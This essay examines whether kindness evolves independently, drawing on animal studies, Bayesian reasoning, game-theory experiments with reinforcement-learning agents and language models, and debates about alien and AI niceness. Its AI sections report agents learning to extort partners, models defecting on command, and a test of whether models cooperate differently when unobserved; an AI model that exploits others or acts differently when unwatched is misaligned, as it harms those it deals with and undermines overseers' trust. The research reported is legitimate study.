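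When the signal is strong, testing another close relative adds little. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein devised a method that allows for this. As *Epistasis between antibiotic resistance mutations and genetic background shape the fitness effect* explains, it compares two close relatives with each other, then compares their average with a third species. If a marmoset scored 90% on a test of generosity, a tamarin 80% and a macaque 10%, the marmoset and tamarin would differ by 10 points, and their average would be 75 points above the macaque's score. Only the second difference would be evidence about cooperative breeding, because the marmoset and the tamarin both breed cooperatively.

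The generosity scores we have vary too much between groups of the same species for us to infer much about how many times kindness evolved independently. In the group service test, for example, one group of Japanese macaques scored zero and another about 70%, so testing one group per species can't show how closely generosity follows the family tree.

### A hormone older than mammals

The main reason to think kind animals share an inheritance is that they share hormones. Oxytocin, which prairie voles need to console their companions, has a close counterpart in every vertebrate examined so far, according to *Oxytocin Receptors Regulate Social Preference in Zebrafish*. Birds have mesotocin and bony fish have isotocin. All three hormones are chains of nine amino acids, and isotocin differs from the usual mammalian oxytocin in only two of them. Vasopressin, which affects how mice care for companions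 in pain, belongs to the same family.

The fish form of oxytocin helps fear spread. *Evolutionarily conserved role of oxytocin in social fear contagion in zebrafish* (Akinrinade, Kareklas and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which a zebrafish watched a shoal in a neighbouring tank. The researchers gave the shoal either plain water or a substance that injured zebrafish release from their skin, which makes other zebrafish dart, then freeze. The observer couldn't smell the substance, but it froze more when it saw the shoal in distress. Mutant fish that lacked the hormone, or either of its two receptors, did not freeze significantly more. Injecting oxytocin restored the response in fish that couldn't make their own.

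To test whether the observers were only copying what they saw, Akinrinade and colleagues showed each fish videos of the same individual on two screens, swimming normally on one and in distress on the other. Both screens then showed it swimming normally. Ordinary fish preferred to be near the screen where they had seen distress, while the mutants preferred the other one. The mutants had turned towards the distressed fish as much as the others had, so they had noticed it. Akinrinade and colleagues suggest that the approach may be prosocial, since company calms frightened zebrafish, but say this needs more evidence. An observer might also approach to find out more about the danger.

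The ancestors of zebrafish and mammals split more than 400 million years ago. Emotional contagion depends on the same hormone in both, and the brain regions involved also seem to correspond. This makes a single origin more likely, although the hormone could have evolved the same role twice.

But an animal can catch another's fear without caring about it. The ecologist Carl Safina told the Associated Press (2023) that contagious fear helps an animal stay alive when a member of its group spots a predator. The biologist Hans Hofmann compared oxytocin to a thermostat that sets what is socially important at the moment, so an animal may flee or court a mate. *Social isolation modulates appetite and avoidance behavior via a common oxytocinergic circuit* raises the possibility that the hormone does not promote friendly behaviour in zebrafish at all, and cites an experiment in which fish without a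 working oxytocin receptor developed social behaviour more readily. The common ancestor of fish and mammals may therefore have passed on some of the mechanisms involved in kindness without being kind itself.

### Parental care as the root of concern

The psychologist Stephanie Preston and the primatologist Frans de Waal have argued that concern for others began with parental care. A parent that is upset by its infant's distress has a reason to relieve that distress, and a species that already has this response may come to extend it to others. *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes* sets out a version in which empathy first promoted the care of helpless young relatives, then spread to other members of the group during primate evolution.

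The philosopher Patricia Churchland has a similar view. In *The Neurobiological Platform for Moral Values* (2015), she describes caring as one of four brain processes on which morality depends. In an earlier talk, summarised in the Gifford Lectures' *Morality and the Mammalian Brain* (2010), she suggested that in mammals, and possibly birds, the circuits an animal uses to look after itself came to cover its offspring too, and that in some species this concern then widened to kin, mates, friends or even strangers.

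In *Parental Brain Through Time*, Kuroda, Fukumitsu and colleagues review research on the medial preoptic area, a small region at the base of the forebrain. When researchers destroyed its central part in mice of either sex, the mice stopped retrieving pups and began to kill them, but still fed and moved normally. Other experiments link the preoptic area to parental care in doves, turkeys, poison frogs and fish. Parental care has probably evolved many times among vertebrates, yet it keeps depending on the same region. Kuroda and colleagues propose, as a working hypothesis, that empathy and altruism among adult mammals reuse this circuit.

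If they are right, disabling the circuit should also make an animal less likely to comfort a distressed adult. But parental care can't be enough by itself, because every mammal mother nurses her young, yet meadow voles don't groom stressed companions any more than calm ones. Parental care may still be necessary, in which case kindness could have arisen only in lineages whose ancestors already looked after their young.

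### Did birds get there separately?

Birds are the best candidates for a second origin. The median of 30 genetic estimates in *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution* (Long, Niedźwiedzki and colleagues, 2025) puts the last common ancestor of birds and mammals at 319 million years ago. The paper also describes clawed footprints from Australia that probably push the date back by at least 35 million years.

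Mammal and bird brains now look very different. Much of a mammal's complex thinking depends on the neocortex, an outer sheet with six layers of cells, while birds have clusters of cells without such layers. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) recounts a long dispute over how these structures evolved. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that the bird clusters contain circuits much like those of the neocortex, and concluded that both groups had inherited them. Luis Puelles later found that the two structures grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

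Two studies published in February 2025 mostly support the view that birds and mammals evolved complex brains separately. In one, Fernando García-Moreno's team followed developing brain cells in chickens, mice and geckos. The finished circuits of birds and mammals were similar, but they formed in different places, at different times and in a different order. In the other, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2025), Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues catalogued the cells of the chicken brain. The University of the Basque Country's *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* (2025) explains that birds have kept most of the inhibitory cells found in other vertebrates, while most of their excitatory cells have evolved in their own way.

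This is good evidence that birds and mammals evolved intelligence separately, but weaker evidence that they evolved kindness separately, because the studies dealt with the pallium, the part of the brain that includes the neocortex. The preoptic area lies outside the pallium and is probably much older. A raven may use circuits found only in birds to recognise a companion that has lost a fight, while circuits it shares with chimpanzees may motivate it to approach.

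Parental care seems to have evolved separately in birds and mammals. Moore and Varricchio (2016), in *The Evolution of Diapsid Reproductive Strategy with Inferences about Extinct Taxa*, mapped it on a family tree of 472 living reptiles and birds. Based on the living species alone, their common ancestor was about twice as likely to have had maternal care as no care. When Moore and Varricchio added nine kinds of dinosaur known from fossil nests, the analysis favored an ancestor with no care. Crocodilians and the dinosaur line that led to birds then appeared to have evolved care independently. That ancestor lived after the split from mammals, so birds probably did not inherit parental care from any ancestor they share with mammals.

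*Aggregations and parental care in the Early Triassic basal cynodonts* describes fossils of young cynodonts, early relatives of mammals, lying close to an adult. They lived about 250 million years ago, long after their line split from the one leading to reptiles and birds. Nine dinosaurs were enough to reverse the conclusion about reptiles and birds, so further fossils could change it again. Moore and Varricchio call their account preliminary.

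Concern for others has probably evolved at least once in mammals and perhaps separately in birds. The origin in birds is uncertain because researchers haven't shown that ravens share the distress of a raven that has lost a fight, whereas prairie voles do share their companions' distress. Concern may also have evolved more than once in mammals. Voles, elephants and apes comfort distressed companions, but several monkey species don't, so mammals must have either gained the behaviour more than once or lost it in some lineages.

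### The species that nobody lists

A list of kind animals leaves out those that could have evolved kindness but didn't. Clown anemonefish may be an example. They can live for decades, and a breeding pair typically shares an anemone with up to four smaller fish. The smaller fish are not close relatives of the pair, and the young drift away as soon as they hatch, so the group never raises them together. In an experiment in Papua New Guinea, the biologist Peter Buston removed the smaller fish and found that the breeders did no worse without them. The smaller fish seem to stay because they may one day inherit a breeding place.

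Anemonefish interact with the same few companions for years without kinship, shared care or much mutual dependence, and biologists know of no cases where they help each other. Such species could distinguish between the two hypotheses. Some Australian skinks also live in stable groups for many years, and the little care that biologists have seen among them is mostly within families. But hardly anyone has tested whether anemonefish or skinks respond to a companion in trouble, so we can't yet conclude that they lack kindness.

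Researchers have given the group service test to fewer than 30 of the more than 17,000 species of birds and mammals, and those few are an unrepresentative sample. Researchers tend to choose clever animals such as apes, elephants and crows, or convenient ones such as laboratory rats. People are also more likely to notice and report kindness in an animal they already like.

A similar bias affects research on parental care. Only about 2% of lizard and snake species look after their eggs, but Moore and Varricchio acknowledge that their data on these animals concentrate on the species that provide care. This may have made care seem to evolve and disappear more easily than it does.

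Unpublished results add to the problem. Suppose researchers test 100 species, of which 20 help and 80 don't. If they publish all 20 positive results but only a quarter of the negative ones, readers will see 20 species that help and 20 that don't, so helping will seem to occur in half of species instead of one in five.

These biases don't all favour the same hypothesis. Missing negative results make kindness look more common than it is, which favours the repeated-interaction hypothesis. But the neglect of reptiles and fish may hide kindness in animals without elaborate parental care, which would be evidence for that hypothesis.

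### Putting numbers on the evidence

To estimate how much kindness in both birds and mammals should change our minds, suppose we initially consider the two hypotheses equally likely. Suppose also that if the repeated-interaction hypothesis is true, any lineage whose members meet repeatedly has an 80% chance of including kind species.

If the specific-pressures hypothesis is true, a lineage's chance of evolving kindness depends on whether it has met the right conditions. For example, the condition might be elaborate parental care, with a chance of 70% for lineages that have it and 5% for those that don't. If 40% of lineages have it, the chance for a lineage we know nothing else about is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.31, or roughly 30%. These numbers are invented, but they show which features of the evidence matter.

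Two independent kind lineages would then have a probability of 0.8² = 0.64 under the repeated-interaction hypothesis and 0.3² = 0.09 under the specific-pressures hypothesis. The first is 7.1 times the second, so we should raise our confidence in the repeated-interaction hypothesis from 50% to 7.1/8.1, or 88%.

But all mammals care for their young, and so do about 97% of bird species, according to Kuroda and colleagues. *Prospects for sociogenomics in avian cooperative breeding and parental care* reports that both parents take part in roughly 80% of bird species. The specific-pressures hypothesis therefore also predicts kindness in both groups, with probability 0.7² = 0.49. The ratio falls to 1.3 and our confidence to 57%, hardly more than we started with.

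The table compares these results with those from wrongly treating eight kind mammals as independent cases. The last two rows add two lineages whose members meet repeatedly but lack elaborate parental care. Researchers have found no kindness in either lineage.

| Evidence | Probability if repeated interaction is enough | Probability if specific pressures are needed | Ratio | Confidence that repeated interaction is enough |
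|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight kind species, wrongly treated as independent | 0.17 | 0.00007 | 2,557 | 99.96% |
| Two kind lineages | 0.64 | 0.09 | 7.1 | 88% |
| Two kind lineages, both with parental care | 0.64 | 0.49 | 1.3 | 57% |
| The same, plus two lineages without care or kindness (perfect tests) | 0.026 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 5% |
| The same, but the tests miss kindness half the time | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 33% |

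The negative cases change our confidence far more than the positive ones, but only if the tests are good. A perfect test would find no kindness in such a lineage 20% of the time under the repeated-interaction hypothesis and 95% of the time under the other. If the test misses kindness half the time, these figures move much closer together, to 60% and 97.5%. Researchers have barely begun to look for kindness in anemonefish and skinks, so the lack of reports should change our confidence even less than these figures suggest.

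Shared ancestry weakens the positive evidence further. If concern in both birds and mammals evolved from an old hormone and an old preoptic circuit, it was easier to evolve the second time than it would have been from scratch. In the extreme case, where we count the two as one lineage, the ratio is 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, and our confidence rises only to 53%.

The results depend on the numbers chosen. Someone who thought that parental care led to kindness only 20% of the time, for example, would still count two kind lineages with parental care as strong evidence for repeated interaction, with a ratio of 16. People who chose different numbers would then disagree about how often animals that care for their young become kind to others, which researchers can study directly.

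### What would settle it

A decisive sample would be pairs of closely related species from many separate branches of the family tree. In one set of pairs, neither species would have elaborate parental care, but one would live in stable groups of unrelated animals and the other alone. If repeated interaction produces kindness, the group-living species should usually be kinder. If it makes no difference, either species is equally likely to be kinder, and the group-living species would be kinder in all of six independent pairs only 1 time in 64. In a second set, the two species would be alike in group living but differ in parental care.

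Researchers would need to test several groups of each species. The companion in trouble should be unable to repay the helper, and the helper should understand the device and be free to leave. Journals could agree in advance to publish the results, whatever they turned out to be.

Some living species could help test whether kindness needs parental care. Cowbirds and many cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests and never raise their own young, a habit that birds have evolved about seven times. Cowbirds also live in flocks. If they comforted distressed flockmates, that would show that a species can show concern without still raising its young, although cowbirds might have kept the brain circuits of ancestors that did. Lizards whose ancestors never cared for their young avoid this problem. If several separate lineages of these lizards helped unrelated neighbours that could not repay them,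 it would be hard to argue that kindness needs parental care.

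## Do artificial agents become kind when they interact repeatedly?

Every animal compared so far has a long history of natural selection, and most of those that seem to care about others also look after their young. No living species can therefore show whether repeated interaction is enough by itself to produce kindness. Computer programs that learn by playing against each other can provide such a test because they have no genes, relatives or offspring. If repeated interaction is enough, kindness might appear in them too.

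### Agents that learn from reward alone

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that bring it more reward. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), pairs of such learners played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, starting from random behaviour and with no human examples. The payoffs were equivalent to a game in which helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the partner 2. The learners valued future rewards as if there were a 96% chance of another round. Tit for tat can resist defectors in this game when that chance is above 50%, so cooperation should have been possible. But ordinary learners ended up averaging −1.98 per round, on a scale where mutual defection brings −2 and mutual cooperation −1.

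The learners failed to cooperate because each treats its partner as a fixed part of its surroundings. At first the partner acts more or less at random, so it is about as likely to help after a refusal as after a favour. Refusing therefore earns 1 more than helping in every round, and both learners shift towards it. Once both always refuse, they keep refusing, for the same reason that a lone tit-for-tat player fails among defectors.

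Foerster and colleagues changed how the agents learn but kept their rewards the same. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its own expected reward given the partner's current policy θ₂. The new learner instead increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change the partner is about to make as it learns. It therefore takes into account that a partner will learn to help if it gets help only in return.

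Pairs of the new learners behaved like tit-for-tat players 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for ordinary learners, and their average reward rose to −1.06. In a second game, two agents collected coloured coins. Each had its own colour and lost 2 points whenever the other took a coin of that colour. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins the new learners took were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when they had to infer the partner's policy from its behaviour instead of accessing it directly. Foerster and colleagues describe these agents as learning to cooperate "out of self-interest".

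In more recent work, agents have learned to cooperate without a special learning rule. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on games of 100 rounds with the same payoffs. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs that helped with randomly chosen probabilities, and it had to work out from its partner's moves which kind it was facing. The agents learned to cooperate with each other under both learning methods tested. When the researchers told the agents at the start which kind of partner they faced, or left out the simple programs, the agents ended up in mutual defection.

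The agents came to cooperate by extorting each other. Meeting varied partners teaches an agent to adjust to whoever it is playing, which makes it exploitable. When the researchers froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it, much as Press and Dyson's extortioner does. When two extortioners then played each other, each pushed the other towards helping, and they came to cooperate. With one of the learning methods, some pairs later returned to mutual defection.

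These experiments support the repeated-interaction hypothesis as an explanation of cooperation, since the agents had no kin or young. They also fit Soares's claim that other traits can serve the same function as kindness. But even cooperation depended on details such as which partners an agent met in training, so repetition alone did not reliably produce it.

Researchers who want agents to be more considerate often give them a "social preference", a term in an agent's objective that depends on how the other agents are doing (*Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, 2026). Usually the agent receives the others' rewards as numbers, but the paper examines whether it could instead judge how they are doing from their behaviour and its own experience. This resembles Soares's account of human empathy. But an agent whose designers gave it a concern for others can't show that interaction produces such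 concern. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) leaves the agent's rewards unchanged and has it model its opponent, so any cooperation would again come from self-interest.

### Language models

Language models learn mainly by predicting human-written text. In a typical experiment, the model reads the rules of the game and the moves so far, then replies with its next move. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues found that such models did particularly well in games that reward self-interest, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their 2023 preprint reports that GPT-4 never cooperated again after a partner defected once, unless the researchers mentioned that partners sometimes make mistakes.

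Later experiments found large differences in how often models cooperate. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in which models played alongside classic strategies such as tit for tat, and the best-scoring players became more common as each tournament went on. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 88%. When that chance was 75%, Gemini's rate fell to 2% and GPT-4o-mini's rose to 96%.

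The instructions told both models to maximise their scores. With a 75% chance that the game ends after each round, a player who always helps a tit-for-tat partner can expect 4 points, while one who always refuses can expect 5.33. GPT-4o-mini kept helping even though refusing would have scored more, and it died out in that tournament. Other experiments suggest that many models don't respond much to the prospect of meeting again, so its helping may not have been kindness.

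Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, varied the chance that the game would stop from 1% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 played the same way throughout. *CoopEval* (2026) also found that models playing repeated games were insensitive to the chance of future rounds. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) offers the most direct comparison. People cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner, but only 28.5% when the researchers shuffled the partners. Most of the models stayed highly cooperative or became more cooperative with shuffled partners, including Phi, which rose from 28% to 50%. If these models cooperated because they expected to meet the same partner again, shuffling should have made them less cooperative, as it did with people.

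*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in a wide range of games. The table shows how often three of them cooperated in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games.

| | All rounds | Last of ten rounds | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic)** | 71.5% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
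| **Gemini 3 Pro (Google)** | 56.2% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| **GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI)** | 1.5% | Under 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The comparison is slightly unfair because Claude and Gemini played only against fixed strategies, once in each condition, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. But the difference in partners doesn't easily explain why GPT-5 Nano so rarely cooperated with a partner that had just cooperated. Rates also changed between model generations, falling from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano and rising from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

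Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have a reputation for selfishness, partly because of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025). In that study, seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common pool, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. If all seven shared one pool, each got back only about 0.23 (1.6/7) of every token it put in. The copies could also join a group whose members could reward or punish each other.

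Ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and people in a similar experiment contributed 18.3. The reasoning models contributed less, from 5.4 for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini at its highest setting. However, o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the difference may be due more to how that company trained its models than to reasoning. Affonso found that a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was.

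The same model can look generous in some experiments and uncooperative in another. Llama 3.3 70B was the most generous model in the common-pool game, at 18.7 tokens, and in the first experiment by Pal and colleagues it always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation. But in Affonso's games it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its partner had cooperated, less than the 22.2% after its partner had defected.

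### Why human text spoils the test

A language model is trained on many descriptions of people being kind, fair and vengeful, and probably on many discussions of tit for tat. Its developers then train it further, often to be helpful. If it acts kindly, it may have learned this from people, whose own kindness may have depended on kinship and shared care of the young. This is closer to inheriting a trait than to evolving it separately, so a kind language model would not count as an independent origin of kindness.

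In most of these experiments, the model responds to the history of the game but its underlying settings stay the same, so the experiment reveals tendencies it already had. Small changes in the instructions can override those tendencies. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five models switched to defecting almost always. Telling them to maximise their own points had the same effect on three of the five.

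### Helping when nothing comes back

To find out whether an agent is kind rather than just cooperative, researchers need situations in which helping brings the agent no return. For example, the agent might help in a round it knows is the last, help a partner that cannot retaliate, or give up some of its own reward to help when nobody will find out.

An agent that learns only from its own reward should fail all of these tests with enough practice, because helping lowers its reward. It might still pass if it had learned a crude rule, such as "help whoever you meet", and followed it even where helping didn't increase its reward, as some animals may do. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained defected heavily during training against programs that did not reciprocate, so they were not following such a rule. An agent earns the most reward from a partner that helps unconditionally by exploiting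 it.

Language models often cooperate even in the last round of a game, when doing so can't benefit them later. Pal and colleagues told five models that a game would last exactly ten rounds. Four cooperated in every round, and GPT-5 defected in the last one. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds, whereas people typically do so in 10–20%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the games up to the ninth round and in none of the tenth rounds, as we would expect if it cooperated only to benefit in later rounds.

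Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but grants that it may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the end. Claude could have produced the figure by treating the last round like any other. If 60% of its partners had cooperated in the ninth round, its usual responses would give a rate of 0.6 × 92.8% + 0.4 × 4.5%, or about 57%. The test works only if the model knows which round is last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 89–95% through the fifteenth round of a game, but the models did not know when the game would end, so self-interest could explain those rates.

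The dictator game tests whether an agent helps a partner that cannot retaliate. One player divides some money, and the other has to accept the result. People give away about 28% on average. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, found that most of eight language models tended to split the money equally, and some often gave away more than half. But Gemini was far more generous when the same currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin". A model that cared how the recipient fared should give the same amount under either name.

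A model may also divide the money equally because that is the conventional answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes that researchers often interpret giving in this game as a sign of altruism, fairness norms or concern for self-image. It also found that reasoning models gave more when the researchers induced sadness in them. A better test of kindness would vary how badly the recipient needs the money and check whether the model gives more to needier recipients, even when nobody has mentioned fairness.

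*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a set of social tests for language models, compares how often a model cooperates when it is observed and when it is not. It tells the model either that future partners will see its choice or that the choice is anonymous and unrecorded. The gap between the two cooperation rates measures concern for reputation. A gap of zero would not establish kindness, because a model that always defects would also have no gap. A model also has little reason to believe that nobody is watching, because researchers read its answers.

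All of these tests of language models also assume that the helper gives something up, but nobody has shown that a language model values points or dollars in a game. It may lose nothing by giving away money it cannot spend. Reward-trained agents do have something to lose, in the sense that training reinforces whatever earns them more. But in the prisoner's dilemma they see only moves and their own rewards, so they have almost no way to notice how a partner is doing, let alone care about it.

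This evidence shows that self-interested agents can learn to cooperate without kin or parental care, but it settles very little about kindness, because the agents that were free of human influence had hardly any opportunity to become kind. A fairer experiment would train agents from scratch, without human text, in a world where they could see when others were in trouble and choose whom to stay with. Some long-standing partners would then permanently lose the ability to help or retaliate. If agents kept helping those partners even though this left the helpers worse off, and nobody had built in that preference or rewarded it, that would be much better evidence that repeated interaction can produce kindness.

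## Would intelligent aliens be kind?

Life that began on another planet would not share our hormones or the mammalian circuits for parental care, so any kindness there would have evolved independently of ours. Nobody has found such life, but people who argue about how intelligent aliens would behave have to decide which parts of our history kindness depends on. Aliens might be kind to one another but not to other species such as ours, so the two kinds of kindness need separate arguments.

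### What biologists predict

In *Darwin's aliens*, Levin, Scott and colleagues (2017) try to predict alien life from evolutionary theory instead of extrapolating from what happened on Earth. Natural selection occurs wherever things copy themselves, the copies differ in ways they pass on, and some leave more copies than others. It doesn't require DNA, and it is the only process we know of that can produce apparent design without a designer. A molecule that copied itself perfectly would never improve, and one that made too many mistakes would soon deteriorate. Anything more elaborate than a simple copying molecule must therefore have evolved by natural selection, unless something that evolved that way designed it.

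A complex body has many parts working for a common end, yet selection tends to favour parts that copy themselves at the others' expense. On Earth, the largest jumps in complexity came when things that used to reproduce separately joined and could no longer reproduce alone. Genes formed genomes, cells formed bodies, and insects formed colonies. Levin and colleagues argue that this happens only when something removes nearly all conflict between the parts. For example, a body grows from a single cell, so its cells are clones. Unrelated partners can also unite if neither can reproduce without the other, as with aphids and the gut bacteria that supply them with amino acids.

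Levin and colleagues therefore predict that a complex alien will consist of smaller units nested inside larger ones, with something at each level that aligns the units' interests. They don't predict that life on any particular planet will become complex.

This is a strong claim about cooperation, but only among the parts of an organism. A killer whale's cells cooperate almost perfectly, and the whale still kills seals. Even when the parts are whole animals, as in an ant colony, those on Earth are extremely helpful, but there is no good evidence that they care.

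The Cambridge zoologist Arik Kershenbaum thinks social life will recur on other planets, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien* (2021). He expects the same of wings. Flight evolved four times on Earth, always with wings, because there are few other ways to move through air. His reasons for expecting social life come from evolution rather than physics, since two organisms on any planet should cooperate if both benefit. He is less sure about help between relatives, which accounts for much of the cooperation on Earth. We don't know what aliens have in place of genes, so their patterns of relatedness, and therefore their societies, may be completely different from ours.

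In an interview with Sean Carroll, a physicist and host of the podcast *Mindscape*, Kershenbaum added that kin selection doesn't require sex. A bacterium that reproduces by dividing is more closely related to its immediate descendants than to its distant ones, so selection could still favour helping close kin.

Mutual benefit and kin selection can both produce help without concern for the one being helped, so these arguments don't show that aliens would be kind. Kershenbaum's account of intelligence comes closer to showing that. He thinks our kind of intelligence evolved almost entirely to handle social life, because our ancestors had to keep track of who had worked with them, who had annoyed them and whom to side with next. Aliens with a similar history would have to pay attention to one another as individuals. Both kindness and manipulation require that attention. Chimpanzees, which also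 form shifting alliances, comfort the losers of fights but kill chimpanzees from neighbouring groups.

An astrobiologist writing in Air & Space Magazine's *The Science of Aliens, Part I* expects technological aliens to have had predatory ancestors, since hunting rewards intelligence. The article argues that they would have become less aggressive, because stable, tolerant societies accept outsiders and new tools more easily. Its main example is *Ardipithecus ramidus*, a human ancestor from more than four million years ago, whose females supposedly chose their own mates, though that is a lot to infer from fossils. Tolerance doesn't guarantee generosity either, since adult bonobos delivered no food in the group service test.

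### The contingency argument

Yudkowsky and Soares think human kindness came from a series of accidents that other species might not repeat. They give their reasons in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. Most steps in their argument are claims that we can compare with what other animals do.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with empathy, which Soares traces to our habit of modelling others with the machinery we use to model ourselves. Our ancestors needed to predict what others in their group would do, partly to tell friends from traitors, and each already had a brain much like the others', so evolution could easily take this shortcut. We wince when we see someone drop a rock on their toe, and they regard this as a fortunate accident of how our brains work, though they allow that its roots may go back long before primates.

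The roots of kindness do seem to be older than primate politics. Prairie voles' stress hormones rise with a companion's, and zebrafish catch fear from a shoal by sight alone. Bumblebees also seem to pick up one another's moods, although their ancestors and ours separated more than 500 million years ago. Emotional contagion therefore probably doesn't depend on primate politics, and it may have evolved more than once. This makes the first step toward kindness look less accidental, though an animal can catch another's emotion without being concerned for it.

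Using oneself as a model for understanding others also works best when their minds are similar. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI can't discover that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own, because it has no toes or pain-signaling nerves. Aliens might have some of the same trouble with us. They could be kind to one another, yet a human scream could mean as little to them as an injured ant's scent means to us.

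The next step is friendship. A sufficiently clever mind could choose its allies by calculation and drop them when they stopped being useful. Our ancestors couldn't reason that well, so evolution made them fond of their allies instead. Friendship, romantic love and family love then broadened into a more general goodwill. Soares has suggested elsewhere that concern spreads this widely when three conditions hold: success depends on more than one's family, individuals can't work out exactly what each favour is worth, and evolution has too little time to narrow that concern again.

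Vampire bats fit the idea that fondness comes before calculation, since they feed the companions they have bonded with and don't seem to keep track of favours. This makes the human sequence, in which fondness also came first, look ordinary. Selection builds intelligence gradually, so all clever aliens had less clever ancestors. If those ancestors lived in groups, as Kershenbaum's account of intelligence implies they usually did, they had to choose allies before they could calculate. They needn't have relied on fondness to do so, however. Rats remember who helped them and return the favour, apparently without becoming attached to anyone.

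### Aliens that know their cousins

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens that were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. Evolution might give such aliens exact instincts about kinship, so that each could sense that one individual shares 50% of its ancestry and another only 12.5%. They might form alliances based only on shared genes or explicit agreement, and never develop a fellow feeling broad enough to include anyone. An alien that followed Hamilton's rule would never help a human visitor, because their relatedness would be zero.

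Animals that favour kin mostly rely on crude cues rather than exact knowledge of kinship. Red squirrels adopt only related orphans, probably by recognising the dead mother. Ants accept whatever smells right, and rats go by who they grew up with. Humans are therefore not unusual in tracking kinship poorly. Exact knowledge of kinship also wouldn't remove the other reasons for attachment. Superb starlings favour relatives but also keep helping particular unrelated birds. An alien could know that a companion was unrelated and still need its help to survive the winter.

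Aliens might also cooperate well with each other but feel nothing for humans. In science fiction, such aliens often look like giant insects, and Yudkowsky and Soares see some justification for this. Ant workers are much more closely related to their queen than people in an organisation of the same size are to one another. Aliens with similar family ties might not need the general sense of alliance and reciprocity that helped our ancestors.

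Ants fit this description, but we can't tell from them whether relatedness is the reason, because they also have tiny brains and mostly don't seem to know one another as individuals. The naked mole rat, a mammal that lives in eusocial colonies, would be a better test. Kershenbaum also doubts that a society of clones would develop our kind of intelligence, because its members would have fewer conflicts to think about. He concedes that bees in a harsh environment might evolve something like a language if they needed to share more information.

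The last step is cultural. Yudkowsky and Soares think Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and gave them equal status, played a real part in the decline of slavery. The same belief may have helped Christianity spread by giving Christians a reason to send missionaries abroad. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to think humanity would have reached universalism another way, but they see little sign of that in history. They add that nobody yet knows whether a society can stay universalist for a century or two without such a religion. Many slaveholders were also Christians, so the doctrine was not enough by itself.

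We can't use animals to test a claim about doctrine, but some animals are friendly to outsiders without having any doctrine. Wild bonobos share food with members of a neighbouring group, and chimpanzees have handed sticks to people they barely knew. But these animals helped individuals in front of them, and concern for everyone, including beings one will never meet, may well need argument and tradition.

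### Where the 1% and 5% come from

Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would be saddened, but not shocked, if only 1% of the aliens we met cared about outsiders like us. They take this possibility seriously but don't offer the figure as an estimate. It covers only care for other species, so the other 99% could still be devoted to their own friends. Yudkowsky and Soares think care for outsiders is much more likely in an alien society than in an AI.

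People also attribute a guess of 5% to Yudkowsky, apparently from a 2023 debate with the engineer George Hotz. A reader's comment on *Summary of and Thoughts on the Hotz/Yudkowsky Debate* transcribes Yudkowsky as saying that, knowing nothing else about the aliens, he might give them "something like a five percent chance of being nice". Neither figure comes from a calculation. Soares has tentatively guessed that many aliens would trade with us grudgingly and would kill us if we were weaker, while a smaller number would be friendly.

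### Christiano's case for a little kindness

Paul Christiano thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are too confident that other minds would lack kindness. His dispute with Soares is mainly about AI, but much of it applies to aliens too. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly ‘nice’* describes the dispute as unresolved. Christiano defines kindness as caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist and about what they want. He measures it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on them, and is interested in very small shares. People kill cows for food, for example, but wouldn't kill them for a trivial reason. Christiano thinks humans would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on the wishes of weaker creatures.

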